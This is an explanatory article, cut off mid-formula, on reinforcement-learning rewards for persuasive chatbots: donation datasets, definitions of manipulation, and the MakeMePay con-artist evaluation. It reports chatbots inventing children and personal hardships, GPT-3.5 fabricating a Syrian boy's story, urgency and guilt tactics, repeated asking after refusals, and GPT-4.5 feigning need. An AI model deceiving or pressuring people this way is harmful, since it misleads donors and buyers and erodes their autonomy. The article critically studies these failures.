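# Training chatbots to persuade: donation, opinion-change and sales rewards, and the manipulation they can produce

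## What is a reward for persuasion, and when does persuasion become manipulation?

A persuasive chatbot is a dialogue system designed to change what a person believes or does, for example by getting them to give money to a charity, reconsider an opinion or buy a product. Developers can train such a system by reinforcement learning. The system holds many conversations, each conversation receives a number called the reward, and training makes the replies that led to high rewards more likely. An outcome reward depends only on how the conversation ends, such as how much the person donated or whether they bought the product. Most problems with outcome rewards arise because honest argument and manipulation can lead to the same ending.

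The persuader tries to change the mind of the listener, whom papers also call the "persuadee" or "receiver". Either can be a person or a language model.

### One conversation, three scores

In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) paired up online workers and asked one worker in each pair to persuade the other to give part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. In one example conversation, the persuader asks whether the listener cares about children's rights, and the listener says yes. The persuader links to the charity's website, mentions that violence in Syria reportedly killed or injured 1,000 children in the first two months of 2018, and promises to donate. When the listener offers to match that gift, the persuader answers that if the listener gives the full 30 cents, "i will have no moral right to donate less". The listener, who helps to run a small aid organisation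 in the Philippines, agrees that they will each give 30 cents. Both then enter an amount privately.

The simplest score is the amount donated. If the listener actually enters 30 cents, the score is 0.30, or 1 if the developers count it as a share of the 30-cent maximum.

Another possible reward is belief shift, the listener's stated belief after the conversation minus their stated belief before it. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, write this as μ_T − μ_0, where both beliefs are numbers between 0 and 1 and T is the last round. For the charity, an experimenter could ask the listener how likely a donation is to help a child. If the answer rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the score is 0.2. Belief shift doesn't always track the amount donated. A listener who was sympathetic from the start might donate the full amount with almost no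 change in belief, while another might become convinced but donate nothing.

A judge can also score how the persuader argued. Wei and colleagues use a language model to check each conversation against a list of 42 strategies. They class 31 as aligned (acceptable) and 11 as misaligned. The misaligned strategies either distort information (false claims, misrepresentation, false promises, rumours) or pressure the listener (threats, social punishment, impersonating an authority and the like). A judge of the charity conversation would need a source for the Syrian figure, and would have to decide whether the remark about moral right was a friendly pledge or an attempt to induce guilt. The promise to donate is harder to judge, because the persuader also entered an amount in private and the transcript does not show whether the promise was sincere.

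If the persuader had made up the Syrian figure, the donation and the belief shift could both have been the same. Only the judge's score might have changed, and only if the judge noticed.

### How a score changes a language model

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce many different replies. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes how training uses this variety. The model samples replies, a reward scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Because nobody has to write the ideal reply, the method is attractive for persuasion, where the best appeal is hard to write down but the money is easy to count. The score can come from a simple rule, such as cents donated, or from a reward model,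 a separate model that learns to predict the score.

In symbols, training looks for the policy π (the model's probabilities of giving each reply) with the highest value of

E[r] − β · D(π, π_ref)

Here E[r] is the average reward, D measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model π_ref, and β sets how heavily drift counts. The drift term keeps the model from changing too much, but it doesn't measure honesty, so it barely penalizes a false reply that the starting model already gave fairly often.

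The studies of persuasion mostly use two algorithms. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), which alternates between sampling from the model and updating it. PPO removes the incentive to change any choice's probability by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, in one round of updates. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), samples a group of replies to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides by the spread of the group's rewards. If the replies in a group bring in 10 cents on average, one that brings in 30 cents becomes more likely and one that brings in nothing becomes less likely. *DeepSeekMath* also notes that algorithms of this family follow the reward signal fully, whether or not it is reliable.

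In the standard setup that Lambert describes, the model writes one reply to a prompt and receives one score. A charity conversation runs over many turns, and any donation comes only at the end. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, call this a credit assignment problem, because an early reply affects the result only through what follows. Developers must work out how much each reply contributed, and there are several ways to do so.

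- The bluntest is to give the final reward to every reply along the way, as *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does for AI agents. The greeting, the Syrian figure and the remark about moral right would then all get equal credit for the 30 cents.
- Jiang and colleagues instead train a model on logged conversations to predict the eventual reward after any given reply, and use its prediction to score single replies.
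- Developers can also reward each turn, one of the arrangements that *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) sets out. For persuasion this could mean asking for the listener's belief after every message.

Rewarding the whole conversation, rather than only the immediate response, can reinforce tactics that work later. For example, a compliment in the opening message gets little immediate reward, but training can make a chatbot more likely to give it if it helps a request succeed eight turns later.

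Training also requires someone to respond to the chatbot. Jiang and colleagues point out that real users are generally unavailable during training. Developers therefore often use a simulated listener, a language model that plays the donor or buyer, though it is difficult to build one that responds as a real person would. Developers can instead put the chatbot in front of real users, log a batch of conversations, retrain it and repeat.

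### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

The judge needs a way to tell acceptable influence from other kinds. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) offers one that later work on chatbots draws on. It defines persuasion as influence that a person can at least in theory resist, and divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives the listener relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. Deception, which plants a false belief, is a type of manipulation. Coercion falls outside this definition of persuasion because it offers "irresistible incentives"; in conversation it is forceful or threatening language that compels someone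 against their will.

Suppose a persuader asks a paid worker to donate to charity. Showing the worker the charity's audited accounts is rational persuasion. Dwelling on what the other workers will think of someone who keeps the money is manipulation by social pressure. Saying that all the others gave the full amount, when nobody knows what they gave, is deception. Threatening to have the worker's pay withheld is coercion. Papers define these categories slightly differently. El-Sayed and colleagues list some threats, such as threatening to end the conversation, as manipulative strategies, whereas Wei and colleagues classify all threats as coercive.

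Deception also differs from error. A speaker deceives by saying or implying something they do not believe, and can do this with a true sentence, such as one that quotes only a charity's best year. This distinction is harder to apply to language models, which also produce false statements for other reasons. Fabrication is a more neutral term for a factual claim with no support in the evidence the persuader was given, whether or not the model recognises the claim as false.

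Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in its 2026 revision, sorts most accounts into three groups. The first treats manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, usually by staying hidden. This fits subliminal advertising but not guilt trips or nagging, which people notice. The second treats it as trickery, in which the manipulator gets the target to adopt a false belief, an unfitting emotion or a misplaced focus of attention. This also has trouble with nagging, which need not trick anyone. The third treats it as pressure that stops short of coercion, which covers nagging but not lies told without pressure. Several philosophers count both trickery and pressure as manipulation. That seems the practical choice for chatbots, and it is close to Wei and colleagues' division into distortive and coercive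 strategies.

Many of these accounts require the manipulator to intend something, and it is unclear whether a chatbot intends anything. El-Sayed and colleagues mostly avoid the issue by defining manipulative outputs through their likely effect on the listener. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an algorithm that tries out different content and keeps whatever raises purchases or votes. It could easily settle on influences that people would call manipulation if a human had picked them. The philosopher Michael Klenk proposes that manipulating someone means influencing them without caring whether the method reveals any reasons to them. Training on an outcome reward alone comes close to this, because the score does not depend on whether the listener got a reason. Responsibility might then lie with designers who took too little care to prevent manipulation.

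### Emotion, urgency and praise

El-Sayed and colleagues concede that their distinction is hard to maintain in practice. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and shames the client's body in the same session. Some of the most common sales and fundraising tactics can fall on either side of the distinction.

Emotional appeals can be legitimate, because feelings often carry information that belongs in a decision. Graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body are not obviously manipulative, even if they teach the viewer nothing new. The trickery account suggests testing whether the emotion fits the facts. Sadness about children dying in Syria fits if the report is true, but not if the persuader made it up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that making someone feel guilty about a seriously immoral plan may not be manipulation, but heavy guilt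 about keeping 30 cents of one's own pay would be out of proportion. Even a fitting emotion can mislead if it distracts from something more relevant, as when a listener absorbed in a war story never asks how the charity spends its money.

Whether an appeal to urgency is manipulative depends first on whether the deadline is real. In the charity task it was, because participants entered their donation right after the conversation, so a persuader who mentioned this gave them useful information. It is also useful to tell someone that a sponsor will double every gift made in the next five minutes, if that is true. If there is no sponsor, the claim is deceptive, and the short deadline leaves the listener less time to find that out. A seller can also set a real but arbitrary deadline purely to keep the buyer from comparing prices. The seller has then said nothing false, so the objection has to be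 to the pressure.

Whether praise is manipulative depends largely on whether it is sincere. The charity listener ran an aid organisation, and a persuader who admired that could reasonably say so, though even sincere praise for the listener is no evidence about the charity. El-Sayed and colleagues define flattery as insincere praise. They class it as a way of building trust and rapport, which make people more receptive to both good arguments and manipulation. They also think a chatbot that expresses warm admiration always risks giving a false impression, because in their view AI systems have no emotions or bonds with people.

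### Why a good cause does not settle the matter

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Outcome harm comes from what the person ends up believing or doing. Process harm comes from the manipulation itself, which damages the person's autonomy whatever happens next. Honest persuasion can cause outcome harm. For example, someone persuaded by good reasons to give a child a nutritious meal may not know about the child's allergy. Manipulation can involve process harm even when the result is good, so manipulating someone into giving 30 cents to Save the Children would still harm them, even though the sum is small and the charity may do excellent work.

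Most people think manipulating someone for their own good can be at least partly wrong, which suggests that harm isn't the only thing that makes manipulation wrong. Common explanations are that manipulation interferes with a person's own decision-making, or that it treats the person as a device to operate rather than someone to reason with. Sarah Buss objects that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that much everyday manipulation, such as in courtship, is benign. Shlomo Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is even typically bad, since it smooths over so much social awkwardness. These objections work best for small kindnesses and are weaker for an invented casualty figure, because a donor who wants to help children is less able to do so when acting on false information.

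Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, an interrogator manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, and the lives at stake plausibly justify it. On a widely held view, the manipulation still counts against the act, so the interrogator should use an honest method if one would work. A donation chatbot is rarely in the interrogator's position, because it can usually cite true facts about the charity. That the cause is good is no reason to think those facts would fail to persuade people.

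## What does a donation reveal about the persuasion behind it?

Research on donation chatbots relies heavily on PersuasionForGood, a dataset of conversations that Wang and colleagues collected. It records both what people wrote and what they gave, so researchers can use it to test how closely donations depend on the persuasion that preceded them.

### The charity experiment

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They first answered 62 questions about their personality, moral views, values and decision-making style. Wang and colleagues then randomly assigned the roles of persuader and listener. Persuaders received tips on persuasion strategies, with example sentences, while listeners knew only that they would talk about a charity. Each participant had to take at least ten turns, and the researchers encouraged pairs to continue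 until they reached an agreement.

Over two months, 1,285 people took part in 1,017 conversations. Among them, 545 listeners (54%) and 424 persuaders (42%) donated. The average donation was 35 cents. Participants could give at most their full task payment, which was $2 according to *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda, 2026). The pair who discussed Syria treated 30 cents as the full reward, but the average donation was higher than that, so other participants could give more.

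Every listener talked to a persuader, so the experiment can't show how many would have donated if only a form had asked them to. Some of the 54% who donated may have needed no persuading.

### Which strategies went with giving

Four research assistants labelled 300 of the conversations sentence by sentence. Seven of the ten strategies they identified are appeals, and the other three are kinds of question. The last column of the table comes from a statistical model of 252 listeners. A positive number means that listeners were more likely to donate when persuaders used the strategy more.

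| Strategy | Example (shortened) | Sentences | Link to giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | Your donation could help many young children | 325 | 0.06 |
| Emotion appeal | This should make you mad | 237 | 0.03 |
| Credibility appeal | This link leads to the charity's financial reports | 779 | −0.11 |
| Foot-in-the-door (starting with a small request) | Just $1 a day can feed a child | 134 | 0.06 |
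| Self-modelling (setting an example) | I will match your donation | 150 | −0.02 |
| Personal story | I give a little to charity each month | 91 | 0.36 |
| Donation information | The money comes out of your task payment | 362 | 0.31* |
| Question about the charity | Have you heard of Save the Children? | 167 | 0.11 |
| Question about the listener's views | What do you think of the charity? | 180 | −0.004 |
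| Question about the listener's life | Do you have kids? | 151 | 0.02 |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.

Of the ten strategies, only donation information had a statistically significant link to giving. Practical instructions may make it easier to donate, but Wang and colleagues point out that the cause could run the other way, since listeners who already wanted to give were more likely to ask how. Personal stories had a slightly larger coefficient, but persuaders told few of them, so the estimate is probably imprecise. Credibility appeals made up 30% of the sentences that used a strategy and showed no sign of increasing donations. The result for donation information could also be due to chance. If none of the strategies had any effect and the tests were independent, at least one would still look significant about 40% of the time.

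The listener's character was more clearly linked to giving. Across the full dataset, people who scored high on agreeableness or on caring about others were more likely to donate, and the statistical evidence for both links was strong. Older people, people who valued benevolence and people who described themselves as rational decision-makers also gave more often. A persuader will therefore tend to get a better score for the same words when the listener is agreeable.

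Wang and colleagues also looked for strategies that suit particular people. Extraverts gave more when the persuader appealed to emotion. People high in neuroticism gave more when the persuader used logical appeals or asked about their lives, and intuitive decision-makers gave more when the persuader began with a small request. Agreeable listeners gave less often when the persuader asked whether they had heard of the charity. These findings are weak evidence. The analysis crossed ten strategies with five personality traits, six moral concerns and two decision styles, which makes 130 combinations, and six or seven would look significant by chance. Wang and colleagues warn against reading much into the findings until someone has labelled the other conversations.

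### Agreeing in the chat and paying afterwards

In the 300 labelled conversations, 236 listeners agreed to donate. When they later entered their donations in private, 88 of them gave nothing and 22 gave less than they had promised, while 7 gave more. Wang and colleagues report the first two groups as 43% and 11%, but 88 and 22 are 37% and 9% of 236. Either way, roughly half of the people who agreed gave less than they had promised. More agreeable people seemed somewhat more likely to keep their word, but the result was not statistically significant.

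The data do not show why people backed out. Some may have changed their minds. Others may have agreed out of politeness, or because agreeing was the easiest way to finish a paid task in which pairs were supposed to reach an agreement. Whatever their reasons, all 88 people who gave nothing would count as successes under a reward for agreement but as failures under a reward for money donated.

It is also hard to predict a donation from the text of a conversation. Zeng and colleagues trained models to predict agreement, donation and change of mind separately in these conversations. The donation model was the best of the three, but it explained only about 15% of the variation in what people gave. A developer who used such a model's predictions in place of real donations would be training a chatbot on rough estimates.

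In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a language model's internal activity, to estimate whether a listener has been persuaded. They counted a PersuasionForGood conversation as persuasive if the listener donated. In one conversation, the probe's estimate fell sharply when the listener refused, but wrongly rose again near the end, when the closing messages turned friendly ("Have a nice day!"). If a developer used this probe's final estimate as a reward, a chatbot could improve its score by saying goodbye warmly.

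Persuaders also promised to donate. The labelled conversations contain 150 sentences classed as self-modelling, such as "I will donate to Save the Children myself". 58% of persuaders gave nothing, but we can't tell from this how many broke a promise, because many never made one and those who did may have been the ones who donated. Wang and colleagues' analysis of broken promises covers only listeners. A researcher could count persuaders' broken promises as well, since the dataset contains both their messages and the amounts they entered.

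### True for the worker, false for the chatbot

A chatbot that learns from these conversations can pick up another kind of falsehood. One worker wrote that they and their brother had replaced birthday gifts with charity donations, which may well have been true. A chatbot has no brother, so the same sentence is false when a chatbot repeats it. This can easily happen with a system like Zeng and colleagues', which mostly replies with sentences taken from the human conversations.

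In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) measured how common such sentences are. They took about 100 short exchanges from each of nine sources that developers use to train dialogue systems, and asked people whether a machine could truthfully give the reply. Whether raters imagined a humanoid robot or a chatbot made little difference. For PersuasionForGood, in which the machine took the persuader's part, raters considered about 10% of the replies impossible. This rate is fairly low compared with about half for sentences from a set of invented personal profiles and around 30% for those from a collection of small talk.

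However, if a chatbot sends ten such messages in a conversation, and each independently has a 10% chance of being impossible for a machine, the chance that at least one is impossible is about 65%. The 10% figure may also leave out some false statements. A rater might accept "I will match your donation" because a machine could in principle match a donation, but the statement would still be false if nobody had given the chatbot money to donate.

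Raters could accept a statement as possible and still dislike it. Six people explained low ratings by objecting to marketing or requests for money, all in comments on PersuasionForGood. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average comfort rating for these replies was 1.5 when the speaker was a machine and 2.3 when it was a person. Six comments are too few to establish much, but they suggest that some people are uneasy when a machine asks for money, even if it says nothing untrue.

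Gros and colleagues recommend telling people who write example conversations for chatbots that they are playing a machine. They also trained classifiers to filter out replies that would be impossible for a machine, but none was accurate enough for a finished product. A donation reward provides neither safeguard, and training on it reinforces a claim about a made-up brother if that claim brings in more money.

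### Donation appeals written by a language model

PersuasionForGood shows which strategies were associated with donations. To find out whether one persuader raises more than another, researchers have to assign people to persuaders' messages at random. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments in the United States that did this. Each participant received a 10-cent bonus and saw six short posts, each asking for donations to a different cancer research charity. They could keep the bonus or divide it among the charities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest, and participants did not know which were which. The researchers varied which charities were paired with AI-written posts and which with human-written ones, so that a popular charity would not favour either kind.

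In the first experiment, with 658 participants, 16 students trained in behavioural science wrote the human posts. The language model's posts drew an average of 1.42 cents and the human posts 1.27 cents. In the second experiment, with 642 participants, 164 members of the public wrote the human posts, and the ten most successful writers each won $10. The model's posts drew an average of 1.33 cents and the human posts 1.05 cents.

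The model's advantage was statistically significant both times. It was about 12% and 27% in relative terms, but just 0.15 and 0.28 cents per post. Whether a person or the model had written a post accounted for only about 0.2% of the variation in donations.

Because the bonus was fixed, giving more to one charity left less for the others. Most participants gave something (90% in the first experiment and 77% in the second). The experiments therefore show that the model's posts attracted a larger share of the money, but not that they made people more generous overall. Participants may also have found it easier to give away a bonus the researchers had supplied than their own money.

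It is unclear why the model's posts did better. They used longer words, were harder to read, and contained more positive and more moral language, but Caffier and colleagues note that such comparisons cannot establish a cause. Posts tailored to the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity raised more money than general ones in the second experiment, but had no significant advantage in the first.

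Both the people and the model had instructions to avoid false claims, but neither the text analysis nor the donations can show whether the posts contained any. The analysis measured style and vocabulary, and participants had no obvious reason to doubt a post that looked like a real charity's.

### MakeMePay: a game with a con artist

In OpenAI's MakeMePay test, one language model is instructed to play a con artist and manipulate another into making a payment. The other model, GPT-4o, plays the "mark", who has just received $100 and is supposed to use it rationally. OpenAI uses the game to test models without training them on the payments, which makes it a useful comparison for chatbots that do learn from payments.

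OpenAI runs 1,000 conversations for each model and reports how often the mark pays anything and what share of the available $100,000 the con artist obtains. These measures can rank models differently. According to OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), a safety report on the model o1, the mark paid o1 in 27% of conversations but handed over only 4% of the money, or about $15 per payment. According to OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, deep research, a system built to write long research reports, received a payment in 36% of conversations and obtained 21% of the money, or nearly $60 per payment.

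GPT-4.5 persuaded the mark to pay most often, in 57% of conversations, but it raised less money than deep research. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* explains that the model had settled on asking for small sums, with lines such as "Even just $2 or $3 from the $100 would help me immensely." Human persuaders in the charity experiment also told listeners that a small gift could do a lot, but they were talking about children the charity helps. GPT-4.5, playing the con artist, implied a need that it does not have.

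Nobody had trained GPT-4.5 to find this tactic in the game. If a developer trained a model on MakeMePay, a reward for any payment at all would favour small requests of this kind, while a reward for dollars would favour whatever tactics deep research used to get larger sums. Even the apparent effect of safety measures can depend on whether one counts payments or dollars. The finished version of o1 received payments more often than the version without safety training (by 3 percentage points) but took less money (by 1 point).

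The results also depend heavily on the mark. *Make Me Pay*, a version of the game for Inspect, the UK government's open-source testing software, offers three. The standard mark is cautious and rational. The guarded one is warned that the other side will try to deceive it and told not to give money away for any reason. The generous one wants to give its money away as soon as possible, so a payment from it is almost no evidence of the persuader's skill, let alone its honesty. The software records donations and the length of the conversation but does not score whether the con artist told the truth.

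It is uncertain how well these results apply to people. OpenAI wrote in early 2025 that it was reconsidering how it measures persuasion. It said that real influence campaigns often depend on repeated exposure or emotional reliance, which a single short game leaves out.

### Honesty, pressure and regret

If developers randomly assign enough people to different chatbots, they can compare donations to see which chatbot raises more money from that group. If they also ask some people to donate without any conversation, they can estimate how much the persuasion added. A single donation shows much less, because so much depends on the listener.

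An invented figure can raise as much money as a real one, so a trainer who wants honest appeals has to check claims against evidence outside the conversation. For example, the trainer could compare a figure with the charity's accounts, or check whether a persuader who promised to donate actually paid.

Donations reveal somewhat more about pressure than about honesty, at least when people pay in private. A listener who agreed only to escape an awkward conversation can enter zero without the persuader knowing. Private payment is therefore a better measure than agreement in the chat, though not a complete safeguard, because guilt can outlast the conversation. Zeng and colleagues take points away from their chatbot when a listener goes back on an agreement. That could encourage the chatbot to give clearer information, so that fewer people agree to something they don't want, or equally to apply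 pressure strong enough to last until the person has paid.

Regret takes time to appear, and neither the charity experiment nor Caffier and colleagues' studies included a later follow-up with donors. A trainer could contact donors after a week, tell them about any false claims the chatbot made, and offer them their money back. The share who accepted would be a rough measure of regret. Many people might not bother to reply over a gift of 10 or 35 cents, so the test would work better with larger sums.

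## How are donation chatbots trained, and what does their reward pay for?

In research on donation chatbots, the training reward usually differs completely from the evaluation metric, which is what researchers measure after training. Papers tend to report how much money a system raised, but most of these systems were rewarded for something else, such as how closely a reply resembled a human fundraiser's or how much a language model predicted a listener would give.

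### PersRFI: learning from human persuaders

In *Refine and Imitate*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2020) started with a language model that had been trained on the PersuasionForGood conversations but often repeated or contradicted itself. They used reinforcement learning to reduce these faults and called the result PersRFI. They did not use a simulated listener because they thought a realistic one would be as hard to build as the persuader.

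Training went through the recorded human conversations turn by turn. At each of the persuader's turns, the model wrote ten candidate replies. Software then scored these along with the reply the human persuader had actually sent.

| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| The human persuader's own reply | 10 |
| An acceptable reply that uses a persuasion strategy | 3 |
| An acceptable reply that uses no strategy | 2 |
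| A reply that repeats or contradicts something said earlier | −2 |

Replies longer than 50 tokens lost 3 points. The human reply scored so high because there was only one for every ten candidates. The PPO algorithm then made high-scoring replies more likely, with a drift term to keep the model fluent. The conversation always continued with the human's reply, whatever the model had written, so training included no listener responses to the model's own messages.

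Donations do not appear anywhere in this reward. A human reply earned 10 points whether the listener went on to give $2 or nothing.

The extra point for using a strategy comes closest to a reward for persuasion. Shi and colleagues added it because they took strategies such as emotional appeals to be effective, but later evidence that they are is weak. For *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026), Petrova, Sokol and State had language models label all 10,600 persuader messages in PersuasionForGood. The types of strategy used in a conversation explained only about 1.5% of the variation in whether the listener donated. Listeners donated in 33% of the conversations in which the persuader tried to make them feel guilty, compared with 56% of the others. Guilt may not be the cause, since persuaders may turn to it after meeting resistance, and donations were rarest when it came late in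 the conversation. PersRFI gives the same bonus for every strategy, so a guilt trip would earn as much as an offer to match the listener's gift if the software recognised it as an emotional appeal.

The penalty for contradictions does little to keep the chatbot honest. The software tracked five facts about each speaker, such as whether they had children, and compared new replies with earlier ones. The chatbot would lose points for mentioning a daughter only if it had earlier denied having children. In one conversation, PersRFI told a listener "I have a daughter myself" and claimed to know what it is like to go to bed hungry. The listener had already agreed to give $1, so these claims did not win that donation, but nothing in the training discouraged them. Shi and colleagues told participants at the end of each conversation that they had been talking to a chatbot. They also acknowledge that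 one of the system's sample messages was inaccurate and that the system needs more fact-checking.

The persuaders in this dataset rarely used the harshest tactics, which is one advantage of training a chatbot to copy them. Petrova and colleagues found threats, pressure, urgency and scarcity in only 0.2% of the persuaders' messages, so the chatbot has few examples of such tactics to learn from.

### One expert's choices

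After training, PersRFI still produced ten candidate replies. A filter removed the repetitive or contradictory ones, and a classifier chose which of the rest to send.

To train the classifier, Shi and colleagues asked one expert to hold ten conversations with the model and mark every acceptable candidate reply at each turn. This took three hours and produced 1,077 labelled replies. The classifier matched the expert's choice on 79% of the replies held back for testing. It therefore predicts which replies one person found acceptable, and those may not be the replies that raise money.

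Shi and colleagues had first tried this classifier as the reward. It tended to favour common sentences, and the model learned to exploit this by producing them all the time. They went back to the simpler reward and kept the classifier for choosing replies after training. A classifier that is right four times in five can be useful for picking from ten candidates, but training gives a model many chances to find the cases where the classifier is wrong.

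The researchers then tested four versions on Mechanical Turk with about 50 people each. Participants could give up to $2 of their pay and entered the amount in private.

| Version | Average donation | Share who gave |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | $0.33 | 50% |
| With the filter | $0.38 | 57% |
| With the filter and the expert-trained classifier | $0.62 | 72% |
| With both, plus reinforcement learning (the full PersRFI) | $0.53 | 61% |

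The full system raised significantly more than the starting model, but less than the same system without reinforcement learning. With so few people, the gap between 72% and 61% could easily be due to chance. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that reinforcement learning increased donations. The largest improvement came with the expert's choices.

Reinforcement learning did not clearly fix the two original faults either. Participants rated the full system more consistent than the version without reinforcement learning (4.17 against 3.98 out of 5), but also more repetitive. They found it somewhat more persuasive (2.98 against 2.72), although it raised less money.

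### Rewriting conversations with hindsight

Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, added donations to the reward. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a fixed collection of conversations without talking to anyone during training. Such a model can learn good persuasion only if the collection contains some. Hong and colleagues reasoned that it is easier to see what a persuader should have said after reading the whole conversation, so they had language models improve the PersuasionForGood conversations in hindsight.

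1. GPT-3.5, in the role of an expert fundraiser, reads a finished conversation and rewrites three of the persuader's messages. The software picks one of the three at random.
2. Another version of GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on 100 real conversations, writes the rest of the conversation from that point and plays both sides. Ordinary language models made the listener too agreeable, so the researchers also trained a version on the quarter of conversations that had raised the least.
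3. GPT-3.5, now in the role of an accountant, discards unfinished conversations and records how much the listener decided to donate in the others.
4. A smaller model, LLaMA-7B, trains on the original and rewritten conversations together, a collection five times the size of the original.

In the last step, the model learns two predictions. V(s) is the donation it expects from a conversation that has reached point s, and Q(s, a) is the donation it expects if the persuader now chooses a. The chatbot then picks its words with probability

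π(a | s) ∝ π_β(a | s) · e^(α(Q(s, a) − V(s)))

where π_β imitates the persuaders in the data and α sets how strongly the predictions count. Suppose that a conversation looks worth 40 cents, and that α is 2. A reply that should lead to 70 cents has its weight multiplied by e^0.6, or about 1.8. One that should lead to 10 cents has its weight multiplied by about 0.55. (The method applies this to single tokens, but the principle is the same.)

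About four fifths of the training conversations never took place, so their donations are estimates. In one example, the listener says they will donate after finishing the task, and GPT-3.5 records a donation of $1. In the real charity experiment, more than a third of the listeners who agreed to donate gave nothing. A chatbot trained on these estimates is rewarded for such promises as if the full amount had been donated.

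Hong and colleagues tested the hindsight-trained chatbot with 15 people, who could keep whatever they did not donate. It raised an average of $0.57 per conversation. A version trained on conversations that GPT-3.5 had written from scratch raised $0.52, and GPT-3.5, instructed to choose a strategy before each reply, raised $0.51. Donations to the hindsight-trained chatbot had a standard deviation of $0.75, so its lead of 5 or 6 cents is only weak evidence that it raises more money.

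The differences were much larger with simulated listeners, at $0.85, $0.64 and $0.40, based on 400 conversations for each system. Hong and colleagues say this is because half of the simulated listeners were unfriendly or sceptical, a larger share than among the real people. Another possible reason is that GPT-3.5 played the listeners. It had also rewritten the persuaders' messages and recorded the donations, so the chatbot may have learned what works on GPT-3.5 in particular.

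### Asking again after "no"

Hong and colleagues illustrate their method with conversations with a listener who is sceptical about donating. GPT-3.5 replies that it understands and invites the listener to get in touch if they reconsider. Hong and colleagues treat this as a fault, writing that such chatbots "often concede too easily".

When the listener says they are not interested in helping, Hong and colleagues' own chatbot replies that it understands, but that every dollar makes a difference. When the listener then says that donations are a waste of money, the chatbot admits that some charities use money badly but insists that Save the Children is different. The researchers describe this as a polite and intelligent way of addressing the listener's doubts.

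That description fits the second reply better than the first. Someone who calls donations a waste of money has given a reason, and a persuader with real figures about the charity's spending could help them judge whether that reason is right. But someone who says they are not interested hasn't asked for anything. In this case, continuing brought out the reason for the refusal, but the listener had to refuse twice.

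The reward gives the chatbot no reason to stop asking after a refusal. A donation can't be less than zero, so accepting the refusal leaves the reward at zero, and asking again can only raise it. If one listener in 20 gives in and donates $1, another request brings in 5 cents on average. The other 19 may be annoyed or feel cornered, but that doesn't lower the reward.

Some rewards penalize refusals. *Simulation-Free Hierarchical Latent Policy Planning for Proactive Dialogues* (He, Liao and colleagues, 2024) uses ChatGPT to sort the conversation into one of four classes after each turn. A rejection scores −1, a neutral response −0.5, a positive one 0.1 and a donation 1. The chatbot therefore gains half a point if it moves a listener from a refusal to a noncommittal reply, while ending politely after a refusal leaves it with the lowest possible score.

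Some forms of persistence are more informative than others. The chatbot in *DialogXpert* (2025) can ask why someone is unwilling to donate, which may reveal a misunderstanding, or suggest that they give a bit more. In an example from *Planning without Search* (2025), a chatbot plans to talk about the charity's achievements but predicts that the donor will probably remain unconvinced, so it decides to offer financial reports or third-party endorsements instead. The goal of raising money led here to what looks like a better argument, provided that the chatbot has real reports to share. This system raised an average of 0.87 in the donation task, compared with 0.54 for a standard prompting method.

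### Where the tactics come from

GPT-3.5's hindsight advice depends heavily on the role it is given. Hong and colleagues also trained a chatbot to comfort people in distress, using the same method to improve the conversations. In one example from that task, GPT-3.5's advice to the supporter is to avoid creating a sense of urgency, which could add to the other person's stress. The advice is also to avoid the phrase "make sure you do it" because it puts pressure on someone who should be free to choose.

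In the role of a fundraising expert, GPT-3.5 generates the opposite advice. Its feedback includes the comment that one persuader "could have built a sense of urgency", and a suggestion to ask how much the listener would feel comfortable giving "at this moment". Another suggestion is to add the story of Ahmad, a boy in Syria who can now go to school safely thanks to donors. No such boy is mentioned in the conversation, so the story is fabricated, and a chatbot trained on the rewritten conversation can learn to tell similar stories.

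The trained chatbot shows similar habits in its sample conversations. It tells a busy parent, "I have children of my own", then describes children dying of cholera. Hong and colleagues present this exchange as evidence that the chatbot can adapt its appeals to the listener. They add that developers could combine their method with information retrieval to reduce false claims, but they did not do this.

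### A reward with three parts

Zeng and colleagues tried to discourage empty promises directly. Their chatbot first picks one of 27 strategies, such as praising the listener or asking for an amount, then looks for a matching sentence in the human conversations. If it finds nothing suitable, a language model writes one. It bases the strategy on the conversation so far and an 81-number estimate of the listener's personality, which it updates after every exchange. The chatbot learned mainly from 1,000 conversations with a listener simulated by the language model Mistral.

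The reward adds up three scores:

reward = 0.4 × agreement + 0.4 × donation − 0.2 × change of mind

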